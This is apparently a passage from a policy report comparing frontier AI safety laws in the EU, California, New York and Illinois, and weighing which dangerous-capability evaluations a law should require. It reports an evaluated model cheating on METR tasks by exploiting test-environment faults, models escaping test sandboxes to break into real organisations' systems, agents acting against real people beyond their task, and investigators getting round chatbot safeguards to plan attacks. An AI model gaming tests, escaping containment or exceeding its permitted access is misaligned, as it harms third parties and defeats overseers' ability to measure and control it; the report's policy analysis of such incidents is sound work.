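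SB 53 also seems to leave a gap for companies that modify other people's models. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount. A company that downloads a very large model and removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning would probably not qualify as a frontier developer, even if its version were more dangerous than the original.

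### Thresholds based on money

California, New York and Illinois reserve their most demanding duties for "large" frontier developers. In California and New York, these are frontier developers whose gross revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a rich corporation from avoiding the duties by putting its AI research in a small subsidiary. The revenue can come from any business, so a supermarket chain that trained a big enough model would count as large even if it never sold access to the model.

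Revenue is a poor measure of what a start-up can build. A new laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but has no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the lighter duties. Fast-growing companies also get a delay before the heavier duties apply. A developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, even if it reached that amount by February 2027.

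New York originally used a spending test, which would have covered the start-up. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the first version of the RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, including the revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million.

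Anthropic's proposed framework of June 2026 would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several other signs of size, including a market valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI.

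Research spending is harder to verify than revenue. Most large companies report revenue in audited accounts, but "AI research" has no settled boundary, and a company close to the limit might classify its spending on chips as general infrastructure. An either-or test like Anthropic's still seems better than revenue alone, because it would cover well-funded start-ups, and a company that can spend $1 billion a year on research can afford to write a safety framework.

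Outsiders cannot always tell which companies a law covers. SB 53 does not require the state to name them. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the disclosure statements its law requires, so journalists and rivals can notice which companies are missing.

### What the EU requires

Developers of general-purpose models must meet transparency obligations and comply with EU copyright law. These are the baseline obligations for the whole class, and they have little to do with catastrophic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk have four more duties under Article 55 of the AI Act:

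- evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks
- assess and mitigate those risks
- track and report serious incidents
- ensure the cyber and physical security of their models

The second duty is so broad that a developer could hardly tell from the Act alone when it had done enough. The Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a company following it complies with the Act.

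According to CSET, a developer follows the safety chapter's process before major decisions, such as releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating an old one. It always has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

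The developer then compares its estimates with risk tiers that it defined in advance. It should release the model only if every risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. Each company decides what counts as acceptable, so the standard can be lenient. But setting the standard in advance makes it harder to relax just before a profitable launch.

Signatories record all this in two documents, a framework for the company and a report for each model. The report has to justify the decision that the model's risks were acceptable. The public sees little of either document, because signatories publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate the risk. CSET considers the chapter much more rigorous than industry practice at the time but criticises this secrecy.

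By late July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the code, and Meta had said it would not sign. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the AI Act and has to demonstrate compliance another way. CSET expects regulators will still use the code as a guide to how much depth and rigour to demand.

### Three states with one template

SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. This list omits harmful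 manipulation, which the EU code requires companies to consider.

Every frontier developer in California must publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also must not punish employees responsible for managing these risks for warning the authorities about a serious danger.

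A large frontier developer's safety framework must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summaries matter because a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and the public report is due only at release.

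SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing capability thresholds, and then to comply with its own description. It does not explicitly require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, so a company that described a weak testing programme and carried it out faithfully might well satisfy the law.

Smaller frontier developers have duties under SB 53 but apparently face few consequences for breaking most of them. SB 53's civil penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, as does New York's main penalty clause. If a company with $50 million in revenue trained a model above the compute threshold and concealed a serious incident, it would violate the law, but neither clause would let the attorney general seek a penalty.

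New York's law, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of SB 53 but requires large developers to describe their practices "in detail". Large frontier developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. They must renew the statement at least every two years. Large developers share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law. This office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York's baseline could rise without new legislation. The law exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research, and it has none of SB 53's whistleblower protections.

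Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act is the first of the three laws to require an annual independent audit of large developers. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Large developers will also send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of internal use (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

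| Law | Duty | Who is bound | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Transparency and copyright compliance | Developers of general-purpose models (above 10²³ operations) | 2 August 2025 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, security | Developers of models with systemic risk (above 10²⁵) | 2 August 2025 | As above |
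| SB 53 (California) | Basic model reports, incident reporting | All frontier developers (above 10²⁶) | 1 January 2026 | No civil penalty stated for smaller developers |
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Basic model reports, incident reporting | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | No civil penalty stated for smaller developers |
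| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use, disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Safety framework, model reports, reports on internal use; incident reporting also binds smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Civil penalty, with a separate amount for later violations |
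| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual independent audit | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 | As above |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while California's is $1 million for each violation, or 0.005 percent of revenue. California's fine is small compared with what a developer could earn by releasing a profitable model early. A state penalty could still hurt the developer in other ways, because a finding that it lied about its safety practices would matter to customers, investors and anyone suing it.

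### The duties that all four laws share

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the obligations common to California, New York and the EU as transparency reports, system or model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois builds on these. Cybersecurity could be added, since the EU requires it and the states require large developers to explain how they protect their model weights. Under this shared baseline, a company above every threshold must document its approach to severe risks, assess and report on each major model, protect its models against theft, and report incidents to the authorities.

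This agreement is partly superficial. Under the AI Act, a developer must evaluate its models and mitigate systemic risk, and a regulator can decide that its efforts were inadequate. California's law holds large developers only to their own plans, whether or not those plans are adequate.

European rules require more of developers than California's do, but they make less information public. In California, anyone can read a large developer's whole framework, apart from redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons, and compare it with the company's conduct. In Europe, the public may get only a summary, or nothing. A legislature could combine existing duties from both places by requiring developers to reduce risks and to publish how they do so.

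### Proposals in California

California would move closer to the European approach under the state report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November 2026. The state would set minimum safety standards itself instead of letting each company choose its own, and companies would undergo independent testing during training and development as well as before release. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), also mentions a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

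The announcement promises "baseline standards for all AI developers". But Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the standards would bind every *large* frontier company. Standards for five or ten rich companies could include costly tests by specialists, but standards for every AI developer in California would have to suit a student building a chatbot. The bills need to specify which developers are covered before anyone can judge whether the standards are feasible.

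Wiblin also describes shifting the burden of proof to companies. If a company could not show that it had complied, a court could forbid it to develop its models further until it could. This is sensible for duties with a clear test but would be harsh for vague ones, because a company might have done everything reasonable and still be unable to prove it.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and prove that they can shut down their models. The report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health, but its co-authors argue that auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risks will find it easier to test for other harms.

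As of 2 December 2026, none of these recommendations was law. Governor Newsom said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development. Newsom also planned to issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could begin the administrative work before any bill passed.

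The calendar makes quick legislation unlikely. All unfinished bills died when the old legislature's term ended on 30 November. According to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but Wiblin noticed that he left out the cap on self-improvement.

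By default, a law that California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. They could also pass it by a simple majority in a special session. Under the state constitution, it would then take effect on the ninety-first day after the session ended. This matches Wiblin's figure of about three months, though Wolffe says such a law would take effect at once.

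### Proposals elsewhere

The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI companies operating in the country. These companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft legislation, coverage threshold or start date yet, and that the government promises "significant penalties" without naming an amount.

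The announcement came on the same day as the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, which may explain the proposal's emphasis on incident reporting. The proposal would bind companies that want to operate in Australia, wherever they train their models. A rule limited to models trained in Australia would not have covered the incident that prompted the proposal, because OpenAI is an American company.

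Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft federal bill, one of several competing proposals. The bill would directly require developers to test for serious risks, which the state laws do not. Developers would also have to publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer.

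The bill would make it difficult to stop a model. Only the Department of Commerce could try, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident recently disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused harm on that scale. A court could act before a disaster, but it would be hard to prove a risk that large before anything similar has happened. Under the proposal in California's report, state officials could order a shutdown in an emergency without waiting for a court.

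*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, says that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The government's AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test models. It cannot require access to a model before release or act when it disagrees with a developer's safety assessment. The committee identifies ten gaps, including undefined levels of acceptable risk, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. It goes further than the government by suggesting that closing them may require a combination of five approaches, including specific regulations, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

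The committee is right to put the definition of acceptable risk first. The EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all let companies decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, and without a public definition neither a regulator nor an auditor can say when a safeguard is good enough. But the committee's report does not bind the government, and a general duty to prevent harm would be as imprecise as the AI Act's duty to mitigate risk.

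OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to extend duties beyond model developers, so that companies that host and run models, businesses that offer AI products, and users must also secure the systems they control. This would cover a company that carelessly runs somebody else's model, which a training threshold cannot do. It would also spread responsibility for accidents across many parties, which OpenAI has an interest in after its agents broke into other organisations' systems.

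### Should governments mandate anything?

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable.

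Companies can adopt voluntary agreements in weeks and revise them as the technology changes, and nobody has to define a threshold that may be obsolete in two years. But these agreements bind only those who sign, and a signatory under commercial pressure can stop complying. Anthropic has dropped one voluntary commitment, its pledge to pause. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years.

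The government can intervene in the industry even without legislation. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of some Anthropic models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, which ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme. A developer that dislikes regulation might still prefer a statute with published criteria to an official who can ask it to delay a launch without published criteria.

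A more moderate position is that governments should compel companies to disclose their practices but let them choose what those practices are. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on these grounds. It describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws.

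This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, provided that the state can actually verify what companies tell it. California relies heavily on frameworks and summaries that developers write themselves, and SB 53 requires no outside audit. Singer and colleagues accept that the law should not be the last word, and they want the state to strengthen evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. (Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the California agency that receives the incident reports, and an adviser at OpenAI.)

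ARI argues that government should stop relying on trust in developers and instead set mandatory standards, test models substantively before release, and restrict those that pose substantial risks. Developers could advise on the standards, but ARI thinks a company that benefits from weak oversight should not write its own rules. Because independent assessors are scarce, ARI would have the government provide assurance itself at first and later delegate some of it to approved private firms.

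ARI says no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is a fair criticism of SB 53 but too strong for the EU, where developers must mitigate systemic risks. Adequacy is also hard to define. ARI's principles do not specify how much risk may remain after a developer adds safeguards, and ARI acknowledges that principles alone seldom make useful legislative text.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has found some evidence that self-chosen safeguards are too weak. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help plan either an attack with an explosive device or one on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours each. GAO considered the resulting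 plans largely viable, but its investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and it says there were too few trials for statistical significance. The tests show that companies have not solved the problem voluntarily, but not that a government standard would have made the safeguards stronger, because nobody has yet built a model that no expert can get round.

*Newsom*, an appeal by the grassroots campaign AI Special Session, objects that California's state report would give officials the power to cap automated AI research but recommends against using it immediately. The campaign wants the cap now because it may be too late once the danger is clear. Officials would still need to define "AI research" so that companies could not avoid the cap by relabeling their work, and they would need to know how much computing power each company uses for it. Requiring companies to disclose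 those figures first would make a later cap more workable, but it would also cause the delay that the campaign fears.

Other critics accept that rules may be necessary but object to states making them. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork, and a company that operates nationally has to keep track of each state's law. For now, California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions and duties, which keeps the extra cost modest for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The objection will grow stronger if California adopts safety standards that other states do not. Wiblin expects companies to challenge such a law in court on the grounds that it restricts free speech, regulates conduct outside California or lets officials shut down a model without due process.

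Congress could end the patchwork by passing a law that overrides the states' laws. Anthropic's draft would displace some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. ARI would allow this only if the federal law met ARI's minimum conditions, and only for the functions that Congress took over. Requiring a minimum seems reasonable, since a weak federal law could otherwise lower the baseline for everyone. California and New York already have a narrow version of this requirement in their incident reporting rules. Each state can designate a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's.

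## Which evaluations should every frontier developer have to run?

A law that requires every frontier developer to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities must specify which risks the tests cover, when they take place, how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, and what result obliges the developer to act. Without these details, a developer could comply by giving the finished model a short chemistry test on the day of its release.

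### The parts of an evaluation duty

The EU's code of practice deals with all four choices. Its safety text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, fixes part of each and leaves the rest to the developer:

| Choice | What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four named risks, plus a search for others | Which other risks its model poses |
| Timing | A full assessment before the model goes on the EU market, and before any material change to it does | When to run lighter tests during development |
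| Effort | State-of-the-art methods that at least match what likely misusers could get out of the model | Which methods and tools to use, and for how long |
| Result | Measurable capability tiers and a safety margin; the developer may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Where the tiers lie and what counts as acceptable |

California's law, the EU code and Anthropic's June proposal cover different sets of risks, but all three include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so those are the obvious starting point for a baseline. Requiring tests for even these three risks would have changed what some companies do. In July 2025, CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

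A closed list is easy to refer to but misses dangers nobody has thought of. The code therefore also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour. An assessor can check that a developer spent time on this testing, but can hardly tell whether the testers looked in the right places.

Testing a model just before release is too late if the developer already uses it internally. Under the code, a developer should use a model only if its risks are acceptable, but a full assessment is required only before the model reaches the market. Until then, the developer runs lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a hypothetical developer tests the model at each doubling of effective compute (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods), before new teams get access, before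 the model gets new tools, and before the model runs significant internal operations. Another company could choose far fewer trigger points.

Repeating the full assessment after every small update would be wasteful. The code requires it only after material changes, such as further training, access to more tools, or more computing power for each answer. The developer judges what is material, but an assessor can check for changes like these, for example by confirming whether the model has a new tool.

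The code's rule on effort is more demanding. If a likely attacker would give the model software tools and fifty attempts, a test with no tools and one attempt is too weak. Testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its June evaluation. Testing a version that does not refuse requests would avoid much of the dispute about whether refusals count as successes or failures.

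Outsiders can already make some use of this part of the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares it with what eight developers reported about their tests, including whether they varied the computing power available to the model. The comparison depends on what the companies chose to report, and what counts as "state of the art" changes every few months.

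The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. In an essay for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a large biology trial writes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. Requiring 20 business days would therefore delay some releases. Developers could shorten the delay by designing the tests on an earlier version of the model and repeating the most important ones on the final version.

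METR's example framework sets one cyber tier at the point where a model succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Once a model reaches this tier, the company must protect its weights against most attackers and check the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber abilities. METR notes that the code does not prescribe these tiers. Another developer could set its tier at forty hours and have no duty to add safeguards until its model was much more capable.

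### Why a law should not name a single benchmark

Legislators could remove much of this discretion by naming a test and a maximum score, but benchmarks go out of date faster than laws. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. That rise took about 14 months, while the AI Act's first harmonised standard took more than twice as long to produce.

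The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between. The revision addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. If a statute had named the original set, developers would have had to keep using a faulty test until the legislature amended the law.

Biology benchmarks have followed a similar course to mathematics benchmarks, and they matter more for safety because solving mathematics problems is not dangerous in itself. According to the METR essay, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. When models still did worse than experts, a developer could cite a low score as evidence that its model was not dangerous. A high score is harder to interpret, because it does not prove that the model would help anyone carry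 out an attack.

A score can depend on how testers count cheating as well as refusals. METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, meaning the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task did not allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

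| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. Even the lowest estimate's confidence interval includes 24 hours.

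METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An experienced evaluator can reasonably weigh evidence in this way, but a law that relied on one score would not allow this. It would also ignore the cheating, which is a warning about how the model might behave in use.

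There is a good argument for naming a benchmark anyway. If developers can choose their own tests, they may choose ones that make their models look safe, and nobody can compare the results. A regulator could solve this by publishing a list of several tests for each risk, with version numbers, and replacing tests when they stop being informative. Developers would run the listed tests as well as their own. The statute would name the risks and authorize the regulator to maintain the list.

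### A cheap test and a costly one

A benchmark is expensive to build, but a developer can then run it on every new model at little cost. The METR essay puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. An experiment with people costs about as much as building a benchmark, but the organisers have to recruit and supervise new participants each time.

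*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, which ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

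Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

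The trial was too small to settle the matter. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

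By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based tests. Both findings can be right, because a model can improve someone's written answers without teaching them to handle cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Benchmarks may therefore overstate how much models help novices in practice.

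The trial may also understate the danger. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for advice. The models date from mid-2025, and the trial did not examine how much they help experts. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Requiring such a trial for every model would be impractical. According to the METR essay, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four dedicated staff more than a year. If eight developers each released four models a year, 32 trials of the same size would cost about $61 million, occupy 128 staff and require nearly 4,900 volunteers, and each trial would still be too small. The essay identifies a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, as a greater obstacle than money. Timing is also a problem, because four new frontier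 models came out during this one trial.

The essay instead proposes pooled trials, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on each model are still informative. Two trials at $1.9 million each would cost eight developers $475,000 apiece. Funders have shared such costs before. *Latest from the FMF* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the 2025 study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. But participants in that study could switch freely between three companies' models, so the result does not establish which company's model helped or failed to help. Using a separate group for each company would answer that but would require many more volunteers. A pooled trial can therefore supplement a developer's own tests but cannot replace them.

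Pooling also assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial has worrying results. A company that has let the public download its model cannot do this, so the proposal does not work for such releases, as the essay acknowledges. These developers should have to leave a wider safety margin before release.

The laboratory trial's finding that models barely helped is weak evidence against compulsory biology tests, because the trial was underpowered and used old models. The trial does show that expert opinion is a poor substitute for testing. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, and both figures were far too high.

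A baseline can use cheap tests to decide who has to run expensive ones. If a model does much worse than experts on several biology benchmarks despite a serious effort by the testers, the developer could stop there. If the model matches or beats the experts, specialists would have to examine what it can do in realistic conditions. Nearly all of the most capable models would need the second stage, but a smaller developer with a weaker model could avoid most of the cost.

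### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models from at least three firms reached the open internet during tests of dangerous capabilities and broke into real victims' systems, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment, broke into another company's servers and stole confidential information. In separate incidents, models from Anthropic and Meta had unintended access to real systems from their test environments.

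Government testers had problems too. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of their task. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

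Such incidents appear to be rare. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models reached real systems, or about one in 47,000. But developers run many tests, and a legal duty to test would add more. Victims may also fail to notice an incident. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the activity before the company told them.

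A law that requires developers to run cyber tests without specifying test conditions could therefore increase the risk it is meant to reduce. This is a strong reason to include secure test conditions in the baseline. The duty should also cover tests run by contractors. Irregular, which tests models for several developers, said that its customers' public disclosures all traced back to the same fault in one test scenario.

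Some security experts object that cutting a model off from the internet makes its capabilities harder to measure. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments. His company has a commercial interest in how these tests work, but the argument is sound, because a model with no network to attack may look weaker than it is. A secure-testing duty could allow internet access but require the developer to justify it, limit it to what the test needs and monitor how the model uses it.

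The AI Security Institute's response suggests this is feasible. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of the work. It had help from the National Cyber Security Centre and several of its own teams, so a small developer might need longer.

No set of controls can guarantee that a model stays inside its test environment. According to SC Media, OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The baseline should therefore require specific precautions rather than perfect containment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published on 12 November, offers several. It advises testers to consider beforehand how agents could misuse their tools, limit agents' permissions, give them credentials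 that staff can quickly revoke, and practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards.

This is guidance, so a legislature or regulator would have to turn the most important advice into requirements. For example, "Practise emergency shutdowns" could become a rule that operators must run a drill every three months to prove they can isolate a test within five minutes. Assessors could check the drill records. SC Media's commentary adds that evaluators should record the configuration behind every run. If somebody discovers a fault three months later, the developer can find out which tests it affected.

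Question-and-answer tests carry little of this risk, so the duty could apply only when the model can run code or has access to tools, credentials or a network. The Australian guidance has a similar scope.

### Five candidate duties

The table applies the tests of feasibility, skill and referenceability to five possible duties.

| Duty | Feasible? | Enough skill? | Referenceable? | Placement | Strongest objection |
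|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before wide internal use, before release and after material changes | Yes, if cheap tests come first | Yes for basic tests | Yes, if the law defines wide internal use and material change | Baseline | A developer can comply with weak tests |
| Draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could | Yes for large developers; others may need contractors | Scarce, especially in biology | Partly: an assessor can check tools, access and hours, but "state of the art" keeps changing | Baseline, starting with large developers | A small company's model can be just as dangerous |
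| Set in advance the results that will trigger safeguards or stop a release | Yes | Enough to write a threshold; scarce to judge one | Yes for whether a threshold exists, no for whether it is low enough | Baseline | A developer can choose a threshold that it will never reach |
| Restrict, monitor and record tests in which the model can act on other systems | Yes, with time to prepare | Probably, since much of it is ordinary security work | Yes for specific precautions | Baseline | Restrictions may hide what the model can do |
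| Run a randomised trial with people for every model | No | No | Yes for the design, but the result may be inconclusive | Higher tier, with pooled trials | Without trials, nobody knows whether test scores translate into harm |

The objection about small companies is hard to answer because a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded start-up. The law could require thorough tests from large developers first, and a year later from any developer whose cheap tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities in its model. The duty would then depend more on the model's abilities than on the company's revenue, and smaller firms would have time to find specialists. A dangerous model could still go without thorough testing during that year, and a legislature that considers this unacceptable could let the regulator order a thorough test in individual cases.

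Thresholds that developers choose themselves are a weaker safeguard than the other baseline duties, even if setting them in advance makes them harder to relax. The regulator would need the power to reject a threshold that is plainly too high, because otherwise the duty to set thresholds mainly makes developers record how much risk they will accept.

The regulator should also check how much work the four baseline duties require together. A developer that releases four models a year and spends 20 business days testing each would keep its specialists in each risk busy for 80 working days, about a third of the year. Testing material updates, and testing models before internal use, would add to this. A large developer could manage this, but a company that updates its models every few weeks would have to test less often, release less often or hire a second team. The regulator should find out which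 before it sets the start date.

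## What should every frontier developer have to disclose?

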